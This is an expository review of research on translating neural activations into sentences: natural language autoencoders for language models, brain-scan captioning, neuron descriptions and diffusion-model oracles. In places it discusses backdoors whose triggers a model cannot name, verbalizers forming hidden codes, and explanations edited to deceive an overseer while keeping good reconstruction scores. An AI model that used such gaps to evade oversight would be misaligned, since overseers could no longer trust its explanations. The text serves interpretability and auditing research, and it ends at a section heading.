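An activation can always be written out in full as 3,584 numbers, just as a colour can be specified by three. But some of its content may have no readable description that a verbalizer could produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility with the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model may be unable to name its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the model's internal computation. The researchers are not certain that an NLA would reveal safety-relevant information that took this form.

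They reply that this doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. That is somewhat reassuring, but auditors who rely on explanations can't easily notice what the explanations leave out. The team used other methods mainly to check what was in the explanations. To find omissions, the team would have to start with information found by another method and look for it in the explanations.

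But a sentence can sometimes express information that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it for the bloggers' age group, the books' historical period or the essayists' native language. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself. The verbalizer may have added some inferences of its own. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the answers could be inferred without Qwen's activations. Still, the explanations expressed information that Qwen had difficulty reporting.

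Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an explanation may omit information because the activation doesn't contain it, because mentioning it doesn't help the reconstruction, or because the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to express it. Their results suggest examples of each. No change to the NLA made it better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because activations contain little about what the model would have done without the hint. Information about a book's period was available but faded from the explanations during training. Scores for secret words and injected concepts were still rising late in training, which suggests that better training would help.

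Content that a verbalizer could never express would at first look the same as any of these. To identify it, researchers would need a probe that finds the information, an intervention showing that the model uses it, and a verbalizer that still fails to express it after training that specifically rewards expressing it. Chalnev's language test shows why the last step is needed. His original verbalizer could not identify the language at all, but the one he trained on more languages usually could.

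## Sentences for visual states in brains and image models

Bengio gave visual imagery and artistic expression as examples of what a sentence leaves out. Nobody else can see what a person imagines, so a description of it is hard to check. Researchers can get around this by choosing the video a person watches or recalls. They then translate the person's brain activity into a sentence and measure how well it matches the video.

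### Writing captions from brain scans

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan six people while they watched 2,180 short, silent videos. The scans tracked changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of what neurons are doing. Online workers had written 20 captions for each video. Horikawa converted the captions into vectors with a language model, DeBERTa-large, and trained a linear regression to predict each video's average caption vector from a viewer's brain activity.

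For a new scan, the regression predicts a vector, and the software then searches for a sentence with a similar vector. The search starts from a token that stands for an unknown word. In each of 100 rounds, the software blanks out some words or inserts new blanks, and a second language model, RoBERTa-large, generates words to fill them. DeBERTa converts the resulting sentences into vectors. The software ranks the sentences by how well their vectors correlate with the predicted one, with a small penalty for length, and keeps the top five for the next round.

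Horikawa used linear regression because a more powerful captioning network can produce a plausible sentence from only a list of objects. With such a network, a fluent sentence would not show that the brain activity contained information about how the objects were related.

Horikawa kept 72 videos out of the training and averaged five scans for each. When the generated sentence was compared with the captions of the right video and 99 others, it matched the right video best about half the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Participants also read a short description of one of these videos, closed their eyes and pictured it. Although the regression was trained only on scans of people watching videos, the sentences generated from these new scans still matched the right video nearly 40 per cent of the time for the participants with the best results. Reading the description probably doesn't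 explain this, because scans from the period when participants were reading and preparing gave lower accuracy, closer to chance for most of them.

Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference to accuracy, which was still almost 50 per cent for seen videos, so the method doesn't depend on words that participants were silently saying to themselves. All six participants were native Japanese speakers, but the sentences were in English because the captions were in English.

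### What the sentences keep and what the language model adds

The sentences often name the right objects and actions, and preserve some of the relations between them. "A bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same words, so Horikawa shuffled the words of each generated sentence to test whether word order mattered. Shuffling made the sentences worse at distinguishing the right video from others, even when only the nouns changed places. But the shuffled versions still identified videos fairly well, so much of the accuracy comes from the choice of words alone. Some of the original sentences got an object wrong but correctly conveyed that several things were interacting.

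The sentences rarely mentioned emotions or impressions. Horikawa had asked the caption writers to describe what was visible, so the regression had almost no examples of anything else. The same limit applies to any details that caption writers tend to omit, such as a cup's exact position on a table. Even if the brain activity contains those details, a method that predicts caption vectors is not trained to recover them.

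The language model contributes a good deal to the wording. When Horikawa replaced RoBERTa with an untrained copy, which proposed words at random, the search produced much worse descriptions. But when the regression learned from captions with their words shuffled, the search with the trained RoBERTa produced incoherent strings of relevant words. The structure of the normal sentences must therefore depend on the vectors that the regression predicts, not on RoBERTa alone.

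This still doesn't prove that the structure was in the brain activity. A regression trained on ordinary captions might detect a man and a dog and predict a vector typical of scenes with men and dogs. Horikawa acknowledges that the method may rely on typical scenes, and that nobody has tested it on unusual ones like "a man bites a dog". None of the controls measures how much of the wording comes from the brain. Horikawa therefore calls the method an "interpretive interface", not a literal reconstruction of what someone has in mind.

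### Later work with captions and pictures

Captions can also describe things that the participant never saw. Many brain-captioning systems learn from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Yin, Wang and Ding (2026) point out in *MindVLM* that these people saw cropped photographs, whereas the captions describe the full ones. In 12,901 of the 73,000 photographs (17.7 per cent), cropping removed more than half of at least one object. A system trained on these captions may learn to mention what was cropped out.

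Yin and colleagues avoid the captions. Their system compares brain activity with small patches of the photograph and selects the best matches. A *vision-language model*, which accepts pictures as well as text, then describes the selected patches. The system needs the photograph, so it can't caption an imagined scene. It also doesn't fully separate what the brain activity contributes from what the photograph contributes, because the image encoder processes the whole photograph before the selection, and the vector for one patch can therefore contain information about others.

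*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compares how well human and machine captions predict brain activity in the same dataset. In every set of captions, the longer ones carried more visual information, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.88. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* describes a model that takes any sentence, including one not written for a particular picture, and predicts the brain activity of someone looking at a matching picture. Given a few sentences each about people, places and food, the model reproduced differences in brain activity known from earlier experiments.

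Pictures can convey some of what captions miss. *MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed pictures from brain scans of people who were imagining them. The system predicts image vectors and text vectors from the brain activity and gives both to an image generator. Human raters saw the original picture and two reconstructions, one from the right scan and one from a scan for a different picture. They chose the right one 78.3 per cent of the time for imagined pictures and 84.2 per cent for seen ones, where chance was 50 per cent. The same generator made both reconstructions, so its general tendencies can't account for the result.

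When Kneeland and colleagues gave the generator only one kind of vector, image vectors worked better than text vectors for both seen and imagined pictures. Using both kinds of vector worked best. So the scans contained visual information that the text vectors did not supply, as we would expect from Bengio's claim about imagery. Training on captions that averaged 34 words also worked better than training on captions of about ten words.

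A generator always has to include some specific detail. When the participant's cue was only the word "mammal", one reconstruction showed a cat. The participant may have imagined a cat, or the generator may have drawn one because it had to draw some mammal. There was no original picture to compare with the reconstruction.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

Researchers have also used captions to describe single neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, two areas of the macaque visual cortex. Neurons in V1, an early area, respond to simple features such as edges at a certain angle, while those in V4, a later area, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The team used "digital twins", neural networks that had learned from recordings to predict each neuron's response to any picture. They ran 1.2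 million photographs through the twins and took the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron. For each neuron with enough baseline activity to suppress, they also took the 15 with the lowest.

Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed paragraph about each of these photographs. The prompt asked for precise colours, textures, lighting, proportions and positions, as if someone had to recreate the picture from the words alone. To check the captions, the team gave them to an image generator, Imagen 4.0, and compared the new pictures with the originals using DINOv3, a network that converts pictures into vectors. The new pictures were much more similar to their originals than to unrelated photographs. A parrot kept its posture and plumage colours, and a car wheel kept its shape and orange colour, but fine details varied.

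Gemini then condensed the captions for each neuron into a short description of what excites or suppresses it. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to respond to a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye. Gemini used each description to write 15 prompts for new pictures. The team generated the pictures and had the digital twin predict the neuron's response to each one at many angles and slightly different sizes and positions.

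The table gives the percentage of neurons whose response to the best new picture reached the top 5 per cent of their responses to the photographs (for excitation) or the bottom 5 per cent (for suppression). As a control, the team searched over the same angles, sizes and positions with random photographs.

| Area and effect | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1 | 8.8 |
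| V4, suppression | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, excitation | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, suppression | 56.6 | 23.5 |

So a short paragraph was usually enough to specify a picture for which the twin predicted an extreme response. But Lad and colleagues found that the descriptions often didn't specify a feature's position, size or angle. V1 neurons are very sensitive to angle, and the team tried every rotation because they couldn't make the image generator produce a particular one. The angle therefore came from this search, and the 96.1 per cent for V1 doesn't show that the descriptions conveyed it.

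A sentence can state an angle in degrees, so this need not be a limit of language. Lad and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may rarely specify such features, that current models may draw them badly, or that language may be too coarse for them, but their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The weak result for suppression in V1 may have a different cause, since many kinds of picture could suppress the same neuron and a single description might cover only some of them.

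The team has not yet shown the new pictures to monkeys, so all the responses are predictions. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twins also learned from similar collections of photographs, and their results may match partly for that reason. The control with random photographs shows that the descriptions contain information about particular neurons, but not that the descriptions would work for other kinds of picture.

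Lad and colleagues also asked whether neurons with similar responses have similar descriptions. For every pair of neurons, they compared the similarity of their activity with several other measures of similarity. In V4, activity similarity had a correlation of 0.36 with the similarity of the short descriptions and 0.43 with the similarity of DINOv3 vectors of the pictures generated from them. In V1, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.34. Lad and colleagues conclude that turning the text back into pictures recovers some of what was lost in the text.

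The data processing inequality implies that pictures generated only from the text cannot contain more information about the neurons than the text does. The generator probably converted the same information into a visual form that is easier to compare with the activity of visual neurons.

### Testing a caption by drawing it again

Lad and colleagues checked their captions by generating a new picture from the words and comparing it with the original. This check works for any description of a visual state and is the visual counterpart of the round trip in a natural language autoencoder. A bad match shows that something went wrong, in either the caption or the generator, but a good match is harder to interpret.

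Suppose two photographs both have the caption "A red bicycle leans against a brick wall". In one, the bicycle faces left and has a wicker basket. In the other, it faces right and has a flat tyre. The generator receives the same words in both cases, so the new picture can't depend on which photograph the caption came from. If it draws a basket, it matches the first photograph by luck. A longer caption could mention the basket and the tyre, but many photographs would still fit it, with different bricks and shadows.

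Most photographs are fairly ordinary, so a good generator can hide a caption's omissions by filling in the usual details. Suppose that 95 of every 100 bananas in a set of photographs are yellow, and that every caption reads "a banana on a plate". A generator that always draws yellow bananas gets the colour right 95 per cent of the time, even though the captions don't mention colour. The five mistakes hardly lower the average score. A generator that has learned more about how plates and kitchens usually look will score even higher with the same captions.

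Unusual pictures make a better test because a generator that fills in typical details will get them wrong. If the original shows a blue banana and the new picture does too, the colour almost certainly came from the caption. Researchers can also generate many pictures from one caption. The caption leaves open any details that vary between these pictures. Details that stay the same may come from the caption or from what the generator usually produces, and researchers can delete the relevant words from the caption to find out which.

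The score also depends on which photographs are used for comparison. A picture generated from just the caption "a parrot" will resemble a photograph of a parrot more than photographs of dogs and wheels, so comparison with unrelated photographs, as in the monkey study, is a lenient test. Comparison with photographs of other parrots of the same species in similar poses would show whether the caption captured this particular photograph. The network that measures similarity also affects the score. If it gives two pictures nearly the same vector, the score can't show that a caption failed to distinguish them.

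### Reading an image model before the picture is finished

An image generator's internal state also includes the details it fills in, and a verbalizer can try to read them. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) adapted activation oracles for this purpose in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. Their target, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. In this study it took 28 steps, and the team trained separate oracles to read the activations at steps 6, 13 and 21.

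At each step, a layer of the image model has 1,024 activations, one for each small patch of the picture. A small network compresses them into 64 vectors. Llama 3.1 8B receives these vectors in place of words in its prompt, along with a question about the finished picture. For training, another language model wrote about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 pictures. Some questions are about details in the image prompt, such as what a person is repairing, and others are about details it left open. For example, when the image prompt was just "capital letter a", the question was what colour the letter was, and the answer was dark green.

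The team tested the oracles on 3,000 new questions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at step 6, when the picture is still mostly a blur.

| What the answer was based on | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations from a different picture | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| The unfinished picture, seen by a vision-language model | 24.0 | 43.5 |
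| The right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The first row shows that the oracle could answer more than a third of the questions about open details correctly from typical detail, with no access to the picture. The right activations added about 31 percentage points, so the oracle did read information about the particular picture. Yamamoto and colleagues also gave the prompt to a language model, and the prompt with the unfinished picture to a vision-language model. The oracle did better than both on open details at every step they tested. This comparison is somewhat uneven because the oracle was trained on millions of questions in the same style.

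Further experiments suggest that the oracle reads information that the image model uses. For each of eight attributes, such as a pencil-sketch style, the team trained a small addition to the image model that made the oracle give the desired answer. The addition also changed the finished pictures. When the overall change to a picture was tightly limited, the attribute appeared in 40.6 per cent of pictures, against 16.8 per cent with an existing steering method. The team also used the oracle to find which of the image model's 1,375 components mattered most for an attribute. Swapping the outputs of the top eight with those from another picture transferred the attribute in 65.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.7 per cent for random components.

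Some properties became readable earlier than others. After step 6, accuracy improved relatively little on questions about layout, lighting, viewpoint and whether an object was present, which suggests that the model settles these early. Accuracy improved much more on questions about textures, colours, clothing, hair and the exact type of an object, such as the type of animal or vehicle. Low accuracy at an early step could mean either that the model had not yet settled the detail or that the oracle failed to find it.

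Yamamoto and colleagues describe related work by Dahary and colleagues (October 2026), who read a different part of such models, the vectors at the positions of the prompt's words. At early steps, these vectors also contained substantial information about the finished picture. Pictures tended to be better when this information was easier to read.

The questions in Yamamoto and colleagues' study favour details that are easy to name. Their instructions for writing questions ruled out any detail that people could reasonably describe in more than one way, such as a colour between two named colours. A question about layout might be how some bottles are arranged, but the answer is a phrase rather than a set of positions. The accuracy for colour therefore measures whether the oracle can tell green from blue, but not whether it can distinguish close shades such as turquoise 34 and turquoise 35.

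## Why a good reconstruction does not make a sentence true

Many statements in NLA explanations are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the claims it could check against each document and judge whether they were true. Haiku judged that about 64 per cent of the claims about a document's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about entities, such as people, and 24 per cent of those about details, such as quotations. Haiku made some mistakes, but they probably don't explain such a wide gap between claims about themes and the other claims.

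The explanation of the carrot couplet, taken at the line break, shows the same mixture. At that point, Opus 4.6 had read only "A rhyming couplet" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

| Claim in the explanation | True of the text? |
|---|---|
| The text is light, playful verse | Yes |
| It mentions a carrot | Yes |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | No |
| Someone asks for help with the rhymes | No |
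| Someone is wearing a white jacket | No |
| The last word is "rabbit" | No |

The claim about "rabbit" is false, since the line ends in "grab it", but it is still informative. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme on "rabbit", and steering with an edited explanation could change the rhyme. The verbalizer had apparently described the planned word as one already in the text. So checking a claim against the text doesn't establish whether it reflects something in the activation, since a false claim can do so and a true one can be a lucky guess.

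The rates therefore measure how well explanations agree with the text, which is not quite the same as how well they agree with the internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the rates don't cover claims about what the model is thinking or planning, which nobody can check against a document.

Even false claims usually relate to the text. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than specifics. They also give more weight to claims that recur. To test this, they generated explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

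This makes sense if many false claims are random inventions, which would rarely recur. But a verbalizer can also make the same error repeatedly. In the work on secret words, verbalizers mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret word was. Looking for repetition can't expose errors of that kind, so a recurring claim still needs checking.

### Smaller models and longer training

The released NLAs for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the source text. The language model had to quote the passage that supported or contradicted each claim, and it marked the claim as unsupported if it found neither.

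| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of the explanation they take up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 56.9 |

An "unsupported" claim is not always false. It could be a correct prediction of words that come after the source text ends. Still, many of the claims are clear errors. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text gives someone's real name, but it gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

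The two larger models did better than the two smaller ones, which gives some reason to hope that confabulation declines with scale. The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest this, although they come from a different judge and different texts. But Llama did no better than a Gemma model less than half its size, and the models differ in ways other than size.

Longer training doesn't seem to help. For Opus 4.6, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and the explanations got worse as the reconstructions got better. They tracked an index that averages the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects. Its correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

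Over the same period, the explanations became more informative. Lek and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar texts that call for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model saw only an explanation and had to answer a question such as who lent the book. At the start of reinforcement learning, the right answer was typically about 1.8 to 3 times as probable with the right explanation as with the explanation of the other text, depending on the model. Within a few hundred steps, it was about 3.3 to 11 times as probable. An explanation can therefore become a better guide to some facts about a text while containing more false statements about it.

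### Starting from false descriptions

If the training objective doesn't require the sentences to be true, any truth in them may come from the warm start, in which the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn from descriptions written by Claude. In the summer of 2026, two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by changing those descriptions.

They first added an irrelevant sentence to every description, calling for the destruction of Carthage, as the Roman senator Cato is said to have done at the end of his speeches. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the sentence had disappeared. A sentence that is the same in every explanation gives no information about the activation, and explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so the verbalizer received a higher reward when it used the space for something else.

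They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. These mentions took slightly longer to disappear, falling to 9 per cent of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. So reconstruction training can remove a bias that takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

It did much less to remove falsehoods. For another NLA, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false. For example, an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art became a text claiming that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers later had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the explanations for 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly correct claims. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the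 text, because they couldn't know whether it was true of the model's computation.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before (%) | Plausible claims after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The NLA that started from falsehoods came to reconstruct almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but more than 99 per cent of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary NLA lost almost two thirds of its plausible claims while its reconstructions improved. Denamganaï takes these results as evidence that reconstruction does not select against false explanations.

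The researchers suggest two ways in which false text could still produce a good reconstruction. One is that a few true fragments supply most of the information needed. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words matter most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

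The false statements could also follow a pattern. If Claude tended to describe recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" indicates a recipe. The statement would be false, but it would still inform a reader who knew the pattern.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) showed that patterns like this can develop. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes made by filling the slots of a template, so the true content of every text was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false words, which acted as codes. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been given this verbalizer's output. In the slots with such codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor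 wasn't simply worse.

A code may form more easily when every text comes from the same template. The evidence is mixed for NLAs trained on ordinary text. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as swapping in the explanation of a different conversation would. Like the paraphrasing tests on the Claude NLAs, this is evidence against a code that depends on the choice of words, but not against one that depends on the meaning.

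Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin that bears on such codes. Anurin gave explanations written by one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. It could still use them, but reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A different reconstructor can therefore use much of the information in the explanations, but some of it may be private to the original pair. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction comes from common-sense summaries of the text, even though the explanations rely heavily on invented quotations.

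The experiment with false descriptions used one small and fairly old model, and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard recipe. A larger model might abandon false descriptions more readily. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is consistent with this, since its NLA makes far more true claims. But that NLA has an FVE of only 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the table, so a higher FVE doesn't go with greater accuracy across these models either.

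### Identifying a state without describing it

A reader asks a librarian for "598.2 BRO, the book that proves swallows spend the winter under water". The librarian uses the shelf mark to find the right book, although the book argues that swallows migrate to Africa. The shelf mark was enough to identify the book, so the librarian had no reason to notice that the description was wrong.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests an explanation in the same limited way. In their example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to produce a vector in the right region of activation space. The rest of the explanation is about what the state does, which is what a person inspecting the model wants to know. If someone replaced that part with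 the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

A true sentence can also identify an internal state without explaining it. In earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to the answer. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score.

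The library comparison is inexact because a librarian can ignore everything after the shelf mark, while a reconstructor processes every word, so a false statement may make the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld accept this. A shelf mark also conveys something true, because the Dewey system reserves the number 598 for books on birds. Similarly, an explanation has to get the general subject roughly right to direct the reconstructor to the right area, but it can be wrong about much of the rest. This fits the measured rates rather well.

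Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from explanations and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, so the error depends to some extent on whether a claim is true. The effect was noisy in individual texts, and they describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any particular claim. They also expected this difference to reduce confabulation during training, but it didn't.

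Another result from the same experiment may explain why. Deleting false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. If a verbalizer can detect that a text is about the Joseon dynasty but not which king it mentions, naming any Joseon king helps the reconstructor identify the dynasty. Leaving the name out would be more accurate but might receive a lower reward. Training would then discourage unrelated false claims but encourage the verbalizer to state plausible guesses as facts.

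Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. True claims score best because they are closest on average, and related falsehoods come next. They also argue that if the score measured truth, all false claims would affect it equally. That goes a little too far, because a related falsehood is often partly true. For example, a claim may name the wrong king but one from the right dynasty, and a sensible measure of accuracy could give some credit for that. But the score doesn't show the reader which part of the claim raised it. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment gives no evidence about claims that describe what a state does.

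Deleting a claim is also a mild test, because it puts nothing false in the claim's place. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B with false alternatives. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control using topics known to be in the activation, the method detected only 28 per cent. Even so, the explanations' scores held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the general meaning matters much more than the specifics.

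Some of those specifics may not be in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. If details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write in confident detail will have to invent some of them, and reading the activation more accurately won't fix that.

Šekrst and Geld propose that reports use one field for statements that identify the activation and another for statements about what it supposedly does. This would make it clear which statements the reconstruction score supports. They would also publish the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as a minimum for uncheckable ones. The minimum is harder to justify, because nobody knows how the two error rates are related. In the carrot example, the verbalizer was wrong about the words on the page and apparently right about the word to come.

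### Choosing between a true account and a near miss

Denamganaï tests the distinction experimentally by treating training and oversight as two different *referential games*, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In a referential game, a speaker sees something and sends a message, and a listener has to act on it correctly. In training, the verbalizer is the speaker, and the reconstructor is the listener that must rebuild the activation. The reward depends on that one activation, and the message never has to rule out a false account of it.

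A person overseeing a model has a different task from reconstruction. They have to read the explanation and decide which of several possible accounts of what the model is doing is true. The most important alternatives may differ only slightly, such as "the model is checking the user's password" and "the model is copying the user's password". A verbalizer trained for reconstruction has not been trained to make such distinctions.

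Running the oversight game on a large scale would take many people, so Denamganaï used the reconstructor in their place. It turned each candidate account into a vector, and the score was the cosine between that vector and the real activation. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the activation itself, which a human overseer never sees.

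The activations came from Qwen2.5 7B as it processed 40 conversations from WildChat, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation, the correct account was the verbalizer's own explanation. It won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the correct account, in one case replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with these altered versions, where guessing would give 50. The standard error was 6.7 points over 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with chance.

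The table shows how much each kind of change added, on average, to the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation.

| Change to the account | Added error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05 |
| One claim made false | 0.06 |
| Light rewording, with every claim still true | 1.78 |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86 |

By this measure, a true account in new words is worse than a false account in the old ones. The geometry helps explain why the false claim costs so little. The original reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the activation. Changing one token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at a right angle to that error. On a flat surface, Pythagoras' theorem would give a new distance of

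√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

which is an increase of about 0.06 degrees. A small sideways step hardly changes the distance to something far away. In the same way, a reconstructor that misses the activation by a wide margin is in a poor position to judge one word.

Matching a reconstruction to the right activation requires little information. Chalnev's reconstructions in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* nearly always matched the right activation out of 1,000, but picking one item from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. A description can supply those by getting the genre, the topic and a few recent words right, even if the people and objects are wrong. Denamganaï found that the original explanations identified the right activation out of 40 in 95.0 per cent of cases, and versions with a false claim inserted did so in 94.9 per cent.

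The 60.2 per cent may be too pessimistic, though. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true, but Lek and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the claims in Anthropic's released NLA for the same target model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was already false, the test compared two false claims, and there was no reason for the original to do better. A better test would start with claims already checked against the conversation. There was also a faint sign that meaning matters, because accounts with mechanically swapped words, which needn't make any claim false, did worse than the original only about half the time, slightly less often than accounts with a false claim did.

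All the false claims in this experiment were about the conversation, so anyone with a transcript could have rejected "copyright" without using an NLA. Denamganaï considers this the easy case and leaves open how NLAs would do on claims about a model's plans or intentions. NLAs might do better there if activations represent intentions more distinctly than details of the input.

### Rewarding more than a close match

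Denamganaï proposes adding the oversight game to the training. Let s(true) be the score of a true account, s(rival) the score of the best false one, and γ a margin that the researchers choose. The additional loss would be

max(0, γ − s(true) + s(rival))

If the margin is 0.10 and the true account scores 0.80 against 0.79 for the other, the loss is 0.09. It falls to zero only when the true account leads by at least 0.10. Training on this loss would reward the verbalizer for including whatever distinguishes trademark from copyright, even if that detail hardly affects the reconstruction.

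The drawback is that somebody has to know which account is true. Claims about the input can be checked against the text. For claims about internal states, Denamganaï suggests creating the state deliberately, for example by steering a model towards a persona while leaving the transcript unchanged. This would give up part of the appeal of NLAs, which is that they can learn from unlabelled activations.

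Lek and colleagues keep the training unlabelled but change what the reconstructor has to do. They point out that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this to east or west. That rules out half the possibilities, so it is worth one bit. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer. If it answers "east", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. The average error would also be 2 without the explanation, so the verbalizer gets no credit for the bit.

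*Flow-NLA* gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the original could have pointed north or east. An explanation that rules out north now improves the reconstruction and earns a reward. Training repeats this with different amounts of noise.

| Target model | Ordinary NLA: claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Flow-NLA (%) |
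|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions and had fewer writing defects, but the text still didn't support most of their claims. Flow-NLA rewards explanations for making the activation easier to predict, which a false statement can still do.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. While the target learns to predict text, simple classifiers learn to recover chosen content from its activations, and the target's weights adjust to make this easier. This resembles Bengio's idea that a need to put states into words would reshape the states. Dingeto tried the method on Pythia 160M, a very small language model, with a list of words as the chosen content. About 44 per cent of the words that a new verbalizer reported from the text were correct, compared with 6 per cent without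 the extra training. A separate probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. It ranked true claims above false ones about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the training.

The method covers only content that researchers choose in advance, and it needs continued training to keep working, so it can't be applied to a finished model that has to stay as it is. Dingeto also tested explanations edited to deceive an overseer by replacing a true word with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. Choosing the word this way removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that a false word would otherwise have incurred. The probe still ranked the true words above the false ones 95 per cent of the time, partly because it read the activation, which edits to the text couldn't change. It also depended on the extra training, which had made the chosen content easy to recover.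 On a target without that training, a probe that also read an unchanged activation did no better than chance.

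## What translated activations have shown in safety audits

An explanation that is often wrong can still be useful if the reader treats it as a lead and checks it another way. Anthropic uses NLAs like this in safety audits, in which researchers examine a new model for dishonest or dangerous behaviour, usually before releasing it. Auditors often start with a transcript of the model doing something strange and only vague ideas about why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs at this stage because an explanation can raise a possibility nobody had thought to ask about. They also consider an unprompted remark better evidence than the answer to a question, because a question gives the verbalizer something to guess from.

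### Steering with an edited explanation

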